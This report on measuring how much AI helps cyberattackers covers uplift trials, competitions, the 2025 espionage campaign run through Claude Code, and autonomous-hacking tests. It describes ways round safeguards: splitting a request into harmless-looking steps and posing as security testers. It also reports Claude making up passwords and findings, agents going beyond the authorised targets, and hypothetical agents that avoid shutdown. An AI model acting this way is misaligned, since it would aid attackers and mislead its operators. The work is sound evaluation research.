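An attack on an organisation's network usually takes several stages. The attacker learns what systems the target runs and who works there, then gets in through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee. Once inside, the attacker gains wider privileges and moves from machine to machine until he reaches something valuable to steal, destroy or lock up for ransom. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI companies examine such chains for bottlenecks, which can occur at any stage. As in the laboratory, a novice who gets help with every stage but one may still fail.

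### How hacking changes the measurement

Hackers get feedback much faster than biologists. A command usually works or produces an error within seconds, while a beginner growing cells may wait days to learn that something went wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that novices in the 2025 laboratory trial often acted on bad AI advice because they could not tell it was bad. A novice hacker can run a chatbot's faulty code, paste in the error message and ask for a correction, so an imperfect model may be more useful for hacking than for lab work. But quick feedback also lets a control group without AI learn by trial and error, which raises the baseline for measuring uplift.

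Failed attempts also cost little. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one of many similar targets. If he tries a hundred, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If AI doubles his chance per target to 2%, the figure rises to 87%. The uplift ratio is therefore 2 for a single attempt but only about 1.4 for the whole campaign. If AI instead leaves his skill unchanged but lets him try two hundred targets in the same time, he also reaches 87%. Saving time can be worth as much to an attacker as gaining skill, and a trial that records only who finished will miss it. (The sum treats attempts as independent, which they are not if defenders notice the early ones and warn others.)

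Hacking needs no laboratory, so researchers can build a realistic copy of a company network and let participants attack it with the tools a criminal would use. Biological studies have to substitute harmless viruses for dangerous ones. However, the targets in most hacking exercises are not actively defended. If the model can run commands, it can also do the exercise itself, and the participant's score may then mostly reflect the model's ability.

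The hardest choice is which harm to measure. Biological risk assessments concentrate on rare catastrophes, whereas hackers cause harm through many small crimes as well as a few very large attacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat uplift that adds up across many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps one actor mount a large attack. If AI raised the success rate of 100,000 would-be criminals from 5% to 7%, 2,000 more would succeed. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

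Success rates also don't measure whether attackers adopt the tools or what they gain from them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators should assess both. In its case study of chatbots as hacking assistants, the models complied with most requests and were moderately accurate, but it rated the overall risk as only moderate because the help gave attackers little practical advantage. That rating applies to models from early 2025 or before.

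### The RAND trial

Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run the largest randomised trial of AI help for hackers among the studies discussed here. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to AI. The experiment ran between September 2025 and January 2026. To learn about attackers below expert level, the team compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

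The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which a person proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The challenges formed three attack chains, which tested network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

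On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and call the evidence that novices gained more than technical participants "limited".

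RAND's summary gives these estimates without confidence intervals, but the number of participants allows a rough calculation. If novices made up half the sample and all of them tried the easiest chain, about 39 had AI and 39 did not. With completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points. The true gain for novices could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to 40 points. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 30 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The margin of error would be narrower if completion rates were very low or very high, and wider if fewer people attempted the chain.

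The comparison between the skill groups is even weaker. Their gains differ by 13 points, but on the same assumptions the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points, because it combines the uncertainty in both groups' gains. The results are therefore consistent with AI helping novices far more than technical people, but also with it helping technical people more.

The harder chains also don't show that AI was useless, because too few people finished them, as in the laboratory trial. Even if all 78 or so people with AI had tried a hard chain and failed, their true success rate could have been nearly 4%. That rate would be worrying in biology or hacking if thousands of people were trying.

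### The onboarding effect

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every step. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to keep going. A beginner who does not know which program to open may give up in the first hour, and a chatbot can help him get started even if it adds little later.

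Early questions are also likely to be easier, and only people who answer them can attempt the later ones, so the way the chains were built could explain some of the pattern. If the effect is real, it could increase both the number of people who attempt attacks and their chance of success. But the trial could show only whether AI kept participants working towards a goal the researchers had set, not whether it would lead someone to take up hacking.

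Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies prioritise not enabling new attackers, and that corporate security teams expect attackers to persist for longer. They also want future studies to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

### Speed and refusals

Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. The novice figure is slightly above the twofold time saving that OpenAI gave in 2023 as an example of a large gain for people running cyberattacks. Both figures cover only people who finished, so they would understate the time saved if AI helped slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, because those participants would lower the AI group's average speed.

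Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial used models with their safety filters off. RAND's results are therefore closer than that trial's to what an ordinary user of those products would have gained, but they may understate the gain for someone who can get round the safeguards.

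The results are also specific to the chatbots of 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could solve every one of the same challenges in under an hour.

### Low-skill attacks and partial progress

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found clearer gains by setting easier tasks and counting partial progress. A "script kiddie" is a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker who relies on other people's code. The team designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt and divided each into smaller steps, which experts checked for feasibility.

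They first tested ten models, which rarely refused a request split into harmless-looking steps, even though the same models identified the danger when asked about it separately. Most produced complete, working code. RAND's participants may have met more refusals because they did not know how to divide a task this way, although the tasks and models also differed.

In a second experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-generated code and others with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and were ahead on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, gave a 59% chance that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it. This result was less conclusive because its interval, 46% to 72%, included 50%, which means no difference.

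This is better evidence of uplift than RAND obtained, but it concerns a smaller achievement. Getting one step further may enable an attacker to finish, or it may be no use to him because he still cannot.

Che and colleagues also report that weaker participants gained most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain could be regression to the mean. If researchers rank people by one score, the lowest scorers include some who were unlucky, and they will tend to do better next time with or without help.

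### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what compiled software does without seeing the code its programmers wrote. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to study malware. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two programs, one with AI and one without. Two researchers graded each written explanation from 0 to 8, and the team divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

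AI roughly doubled the novices' scoring rate, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute (a 98% rise before rounding). The experts' rate barely changed, and with AI there was no statistically significant gap between the two groups. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

Points per minute can be a misleading measure because people chose when to stop. Someone who collects a few easy points and leaves early may score well without understanding enough to exploit a flaw. The "novices" also averaged two years' experience, compared with six for the experts, so they may have been more like RAND's technical participants than its novices.

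For experts, the gains and losses from using AI largely cancelled out. EURECOM, a French research school that took part in the study, reports in a summary that experts identified standard algorithms two to three times faster with AI and often spent the time saved on unfamiliar code. But in about a fifth of sessions, participants pursued flaws that the AI had invented, which made them take up to twice as long. Experts were among those most affected. Participants could read the program but not run it, so they had no quick feedback to expose these errors.

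### Trained people with AI agents

The largest gains came in a more recent experiment with a more capable tool. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which a client authorises people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent that could write and run code. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network.

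Participants with the AI agent scored 65.95 on average, compared with 26.75 for those without it. The assisted participant did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 participants entered the outer part of the network, which was easy to do. Thirteen of the 20 with the agent then found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. That is an uplift ratio of 4.3 and a difference of 50 percentage points.

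AI did not make up for all differences in skill. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without it, while the best score with AI was 135. People also still added something to the agent. When Yu and colleagues ran it alone, it scored 76, more than the average person using it, but it never got into the internal network. This was a single run with one model, and stronger models might not have needed the help. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

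AI also made people less careful about what they attacked. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI went beyond the authorised targets, compared with two of those without it. Criminals have no authorised scope, but this suggests that their AI-assisted attacks may spread to systems they never meant to touch.

One weakness of the comparison is that working without AI is now unusual. In a survey by the same team, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for that work in the previous year. A control group that has to give up its normal tools may do worse than it would have before those tools existed.

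### Why competitions favour the experienced

Hacking competitions provide much larger samples, but teams aren't randomly assigned to use AI. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that directed AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges, held in November 2025. The company, which sells cybersecurity training, reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams. That ratio fell to 2.3 among the top 10% of teams and 1.69 among the top 5%. The AI teams' speed advantage grew with rank, from 43% among all teams that solved a challenge to 312% among the top 5%.

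The 3.2 figure probably overstates uplift. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams, and many of those human teams may have been casual entrants. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. Hack The Box also averaged the ratios for each challenge, which gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge at 40% against 20%, and another at 5% against 1%, the average ratio is 3.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high.

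Accounts of the speed results differ. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The company compared median times on each challenge. An average over all solved challenges could make AI teams look slower if they solved more of the hard ones, so the reports may not contradict each other.

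Even so, the top 5% is a poor proxy for experts, because a team could reach it through skill, a better agent or both. If the company took the top 5% of each group, the top AI group had only six teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

In a later competition in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agent accounts, but only 33 of the top 100 did. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this does not prove that agents caused the better results. Strong teams may have adopted agents sooner.

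### Does AI level skill or amplify it?

AI could help weak attackers catch up with strong ones, or it could help strong attackers the most. Some results comparing people of different ability support the first possibility, and others support the second.

| Study and outcome | Lower-skilled or all | Higher-skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues: completing the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
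| Aguirre and colleagues: speed of those who finished | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Basque and colleagues: understanding per minute | +98% | No significant change |
| Hack The Box, 2025: rate of solving challenges | 3.2 times (all teams) | 1.69 times (top 5%) |
| Hack The Box, 2025: speed | +43% (all solving teams) | +312% (top 5%) |

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure improvement. Suppose AI raises a novice from 1 solved challenge to 3, and an expert from 10 to 17. This looks like levelling in relative terms, because the novice's score tripled while the expert's rose by 70%, but the absolute gap between them grew from 9 challenges to 14. Experts who already solve nearly every challenge can improve only by working faster, so counting solutions will show levelling even where measuring time shows amplification.

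The tools differed as well. Basque and colleagues built AI functions into the software, so a novice could right-click on a piece of code and send a prompt that the researchers had written. Participants needed little skill in prompting, although they could also use an ordinary chat window. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a university contest in which 41 contestants had to write their own prompts. Often the main bottleneck was that contestants gave the model too little information or worded their requests badly. Skilled contestants wrote more detailed prompts, while less skilled ones tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer.

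Tang and colleagues add that experience with AI mattered as well as hacking knowledge. Some people with little hacking knowledge but long experience of AI scored well, while people with moderate hacking knowledge who were new to AI solved few challenges. AI may therefore make hacking knowledge less valuable and skill with AI more valuable. The evidence is limited because the contest had no control group. The researchers also measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so anyone with a high number had also practised hacking.

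The most plausible reading is that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts on short, well-defined tasks, where novices mainly lack information, and widens it on long, open-ended ones, where someone has to direct the tool and notice its mistakes. None of these studies tests that directly. A direct test would randomly assign both novices and experts to work with or without current agents on the same open-ended task.

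The answer affects which attackers deserve most attention. In biology, the case for concentrating on novices was that they greatly outnumber experts. That case is weaker in cybersecurity, where skilled criminals are already active and can attack repeatedly. If AI halves the time they spend on each victim, they can attack twice as many, even if nobody new takes up crime. Yet the Frontier Model Forum finds that company thresholds mostly concern low-skilled actors and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the greatest harm. Anthropic's account of real misuse also suggests that AI amplifies existing skill. The clearest lasting difference it found between higher-risk attackers and the rest was the software that the higher-risk group built around the model, which linked the stages of an attack so that the model could carry them out with minimal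 human input.

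## What does uplift mean when the AI carries out the attack itself?

Hardly anyone in RAND's human trial finished the harder attack chains, with or without a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the fees totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers did little more than work around frozen programs.

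The trial's participants had used the chatbots of 2025, so the re-test changed both the model and the kind of tool, and it cannot show how much each mattered. If the 2025 models could already have solved the hard challenges when run as agents, the trial understated the danger while it was still under way. Otherwise, its results were accurate at the time but went out of date within months. Running the older models as agents on the same challenges would show which is the case.

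Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. Script kiddies no longer need a better programmer's code, because an agent can write and run code for them on request. The team thinks it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already break into many systems that lack the latest security updates, or will be able to very soon. This is an inference, because the re-test did not measure how novices fare with the agent. The inference is strong because the prompts required so little, but a beginner might struggle to install the software or fail to notice that a program had frozen.

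### Testing the AI alone

An experiment that compares only people with and without AI cannot show who did the work. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least three conditions for every uplift study: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition reveals cases where a participant has merely passed on the model's own answer. It also allows researchers to calculate a synergy ratio:

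S = (human with AI) ÷ max(human alone, AI alone)

The denominator is the performance of the person or the model alone, whichever is better. S is above 1 when the two together outperform both, and below 1 when the stronger partner would have done better alone.

RAND's hard challenges are a simple example if we round the results to 0 and 1. In 2025, people failed both with and without AI, so U is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and the test provides no estimate of how much AI helps. For 2026, we assume that an unaided beginner still fails and that a beginner with an agent does as well as the agent did for the researchers. U is then 1 ÷ 0, the infinite result that Vaccaro and colleagues call a "novel-capability flag". S is 1 ÷ max(0, 1), or 1, so the human adds nothing measurable.

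That last result is partly due to the test itself. Once an agent solves every challenge alone, S cannot rise above 1, so a skilled operator who halved the agent's time or kept it from setting off alarms would appear to contribute nothing. Measuring speed or cost could reveal such differences.

The penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues had results for all three conditions, though the AI-alone figure comes from a single run. The table shows how much S can vary within one study.

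| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's hard challenges, 2025 (idealised) | 0 | Unknown | 0 | Undefined | 0 or undefined |
| RAND's hard challenges, 2026 (idealised) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| Yu and colleagues: average score | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Yu and colleagues: finding weaknesses in the internal network | 15% | 0 | 65% | 4.3 | 4.3 |

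The average person made the agent's overall score worse, but on the hardest part of the network, people working with the agent did far better than people alone or the agent alone. Whether a human helps therefore depends on how far the task is beyond what the agent can do alone.

### Uplift, or capability plus access?

On one reading of the 2026 result, the concept of uplift applies as well as it did before. Uplift is the difference between what a person can bring about with AI and without it, whether or not he does the work himself. Someone who hires a locksmith to open a neighbour's door gains a way in, even if he learns nothing about locks. A beginner who could not attack a network last year but can now do so with AI has gained in the same way.

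*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a similar comparison with the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the skills, money, equipment and access the actor can use to reach it, and AI may add missing rungs. A state that starts near the top needs less from a model than a novice does. The image applies whether the model advises the actor or does most of the work itself.

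CSIS adds that evaluators should consider how many people a model removes from the workflow. An attack that needs ten skilled people gives each of them the chance to refuse, boast or inform the police. An agent that replaces nine of them removes a safeguard that uplift trials do not measure, even if the tenth was already an expert.

The rival reading is that uplift reduces to two simpler quantities, what the model can do and who can get hold of it. Suppose a person hands the whole job to an agent. Let a be the chance that he gets a capable model to do it, which includes finding one, paying for it and getting past its refusals. Let c be the agent's own success rate and p₀ the person's success rate without AI. If he falls back on his own skill whenever he cannot get the model to work for him, his gain is

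p₁ − p₀ = a × (c − p₀)

A novice's chance of success without the agent, p₀, is close to zero, so the gain is roughly a × c, where a is the share of would-be attackers who can get the agent to cooperate and c is the agent's success rate. If a is one third and c is nine in ten, the attackers' average chance of success rises by about 30 percentage points. Evaluators can measure c by running the agent alone, without volunteers. Estimating a is harder, and trials that give volunteers working accounts do not help.

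On this view, trials with human participants can be misleading as well as unnecessary, because they underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Participants in Yu's experiment scored lower on average than the agent did by itself. A real attacker could let the agent run alone, so its score is a better guide than the participants' average.

But the formula leaves out what a person adds, which can be decisive on harder tasks. It would have predicted no gain on Yu's internal network, where the agent alone made no progress and people with the agent did well. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the strongest all-human team also beat the strongest AI team in Hack The Box's 2026 contest.

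The definition of uplift still applies when the AI carries out the attack itself, but a human trial is a poor way to measure uplift on any task the agent can finish alone. Evaluators could sensibly run the agent first, then recruit people only for the tasks it fails. This would also save time. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that large human studies can take months, while models improve from week to week.

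Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling that gap by predicting U from a model's benchmark scores. Their method fits a regression to past trials to estimate how much uplift rises when a given benchmark score rises. The regression needs finite values of U and benchmarks on which models can still improve, and RAND's hard challenges now provide neither.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Real operations show what human attackers still do when an AI agent does most of the hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

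The attackers built software around Claude Code that divided each operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel, at times making multiple requests a second, and kept records that let an operation resume days later.

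Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from reconnaissance to attack and the final choice of data to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude searched a stolen database for two to six hours and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

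These figures describe how work was divided between Claude and people. They do not measure uplift, because Anthropic had no estimate of what the group could have done without Claude. A well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff or more time. If Claude replaced human work hour for hour, people doing 10% to 20% of the work could run five to ten times as many operations. That would be a large gain in scale, though the attackers may already have had the skills they needed.

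The estimate of the AI's share is also uncertain. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and could see only what passed through Claude, so it may have missed work the attackers did elsewhere, such as building and repairing their software. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale. The attackers' reliance on standard open-source hacking tools supports this, but someone still had to connect those tools to the model. The campaign provides no evidence that a beginner could have done so in 2025.

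Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, argues that checking these claims slowed the campaign and remained a practical barrier to full automation.

### What the attacker still supplies

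The operators in that campaign supplied an aim and a list of targets. Those are the contributions an agent is least likely to replace, because an attacker who left them to the agent would no longer get what he wanted. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

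Attackers also supply the money, though the model may be a small part of what they spend. RAND's $20 covered the agent's work on a set of exercises. A real campaign also needs accounts and servers that investigators cannot easily trace, and perhaps a way to launder the proceeds.

To launch an attack, a person must also be willing to risk prison, or a state to risk retaliation. Agents might reduce that risk by making attacks harder to trace. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by exploiting the progress another model had already made on the same target. If two attackers' agents did this on a real network, investigators could struggle to work out who had done what.

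Uplift trials cannot measure any of these contributions, because researchers supply them or make them unnecessary. This mattered less when skill was the main obstacle. When anyone with access can obtain the skill, the danger a threat actor poses depends less on his own ability and more on his intentions and resources. The largest uncertainty in the expected-harm calculation may move from the chance of success to N, the number of people who try.

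British officials have so far seen AI change the volume of attacks more than their nature. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Between then and 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

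The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point about scale three weeks earlier. On this evidence, U might be close to 1 if the outcome is whether a typical attacker can break in at all, but well above 1 if it is how many break-ins the attacker can attempt in a week.

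That does not rule out the infinite-uplift case. The agency was referring to the tools that agents use, most of which have long been available to anyone who knew how to operate them. A beginner who did not know how may now be able to carry out a break-in with an agent, and it would look ordinary to the victim. Counting incidents cannot show whether there are new attackers or existing ones are attacking more often, unless investigators also learn who was responsible.

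### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

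The Critical level covers attacks that a model carries out on well-defended systems, either without human intervention or with only a goal from a person. A human uplift trial would therefore be irrelevant to it.

"Cannot rule out" is a precautionary standard that reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI acted because its tests no longer showed that Astra was unable to defeat real, well-protected systems. It did not have to prove that the model could, which would have been hard to do safely. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it.

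Those outside tests gave mixed results at first. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. On a separate test of complete attack workflows, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

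### The Zero Energy test

A later government test gave a much clearer result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI's earlier ranges had weak defences and a route planted by the designers, whereas Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route. Both Astra models solved it without human help in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

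Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The 12 successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the lower rate would make little difference to an attacker who can afford several attempts.

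AISI also found that the models treated the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating because the models, given only a high-level goal, had devised and carried out a new attack on a well-protected target.

A configuration error in the test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can get into one from outside. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had less to search but also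 fewer possible ways in.

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the test measured *c*, the agent's own ability, but not *a*. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of that ability because the agent might have done better with a different set-up.

### When the tests run out

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Hacking tests have been saturating quickly, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish between them.

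AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how this happened to a set of shorter tasks. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

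Those two models came close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had capped the amount of text it could process on each task. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the length of task they could handle. The cap keeps models comparable over time, but the results understate what they can do.

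| Test | Defences | Strongest result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sperisen and colleagues: RAND's challenges | Vulnerable targets, no defenders | All solved |
| AISI: six longest short-form tasks | Self-contained targets | All solved every time |
| AISI: The Last Ones, 32 steps | Small, undefended network | 6 of 10 runs |
| AISI: Cooling Tower | Small, undefended network | 3 of 10 runs |
| AISI: Zero Energy | Automated controls, no defenders | Every completed run |
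| Irregular: FrontierCyber, Elite level | Real software and hardware | None solved |

The figures for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower come from Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, so they probably understate what later models could do.

Saturation affects uplift studies as well as tests of models alone, because participants who let the agent run will all succeed. Harder tasks would make some differences in results measurable again. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need live defenders who can detect an attack and respond, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

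Live defenders would make the tests more realistic but harder to interpret. An attacker's score would depend on the defenders' skill, so two laboratories could get different values of U for the same model. The defenders would also need AI tools, since real security teams have them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out the help that AI gives defenders.

### Who can get the capability

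If uplift for novices is roughly capability multiplied by access, then safeguards can reduce it even as models improve. OpenAI reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and, according to Thesis9, offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users.

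A determined attacker can try many times, so a low rate per request does not guarantee a low value of *a*. If attempts were independent, an 8.5% chance of success on each would give an 83% chance of at least one success in twenty. Monitoring should lower that figure by catching people who keep trying, although the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign accomplished a good deal before Anthropic banned their accounts.

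Safeguards of this kind do not work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese open-weight model released in the autumn matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same since then.

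If that gap persists, a freely available model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between spring and early summer 2027. The value of a would then depend mainly on whether people could run the model or rent a computer that could. AISI uses the gap to anticipate when a capability will be available without a developer's protections. For this purpose, a closed model's score when running alone is more useful than a human trial, which might not finish before the open version arrives.

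### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

Today's agents still need people to do more than choose the goal. Security researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a future system that could run an entire attack campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. A common benchmark is what ten experienced hackers could do with several months and up to $1 million, which is about the level of a major ransomware gang. Such an agent would also have to maintain its own servers, coordinate copies of itself, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down.

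The Astra models' success on Zero Energy falls well short of this. They worked for hours in a closed simulation, on computers that AISI provided, with nobody trying to stop them. Early estimates put the arrival of highly autonomous agents between 2028 and 2030, based on trends in which the length of task AI could complete doubled every seven or eight months. AISI's later measurements imply faster progress, which suggests an earlier date. But task length may be a poor guide to the ability to sustain a campaign, because long test tasks rarely involve an opponent who adapts.

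With such an agent, the skill gap between novices and experts would largely disappear. A small criminal gang and an intelligence service that ran the same system would have much the same technical skill, although the service could afford more copies and would know more about its targets. The gang would have gained far more by any measure of U. Which group became more dangerous would depend on what each wanted to attack and what it had previously been unable to do.

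The agent could also take over some of what attackers now supply. It could steal money to pay for its own servers, or choose the victims itself when given a broad instruction. Its operators would still set the goal, unless they lost control of the agent.

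## Can uplift be measured for persuasion and influence operations?

A hacking test can record whether the attacker got into the network, but persuasion has no such marker because its outcome is a change in the audience's minds. An influence operation (an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does) could employ excellent writers and still change nobody's mind. Researchers who study AI persuasion therefore recruit an audience and measure how much their opinions change. Few of these researchers also recruit people to act as propagandists, so few can show how much a propagandist would gain from AI.

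The argument from scarce skill is also weaker here than in biology or hacking. Anyone who writes well can produce a misleading article, and governments have paid people to do so for generations. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American social media accounts before the 2016 presidential election, had hundreds of employees. A model that only matches such writers gives their employer no uplift per message, but the employer may still gain a great deal because the model works faster and costs far less.

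### Reach, effect and persistence

A simple formula splits a campaign's influence into three parts:

influence = R × E × P

R is the number of people reached, E is the average change in opinion right after contact, and P is the share of that change that lasts until it matters, for example until election day. AI could raise any of the three, but cheaper text alone does not raise any of them.

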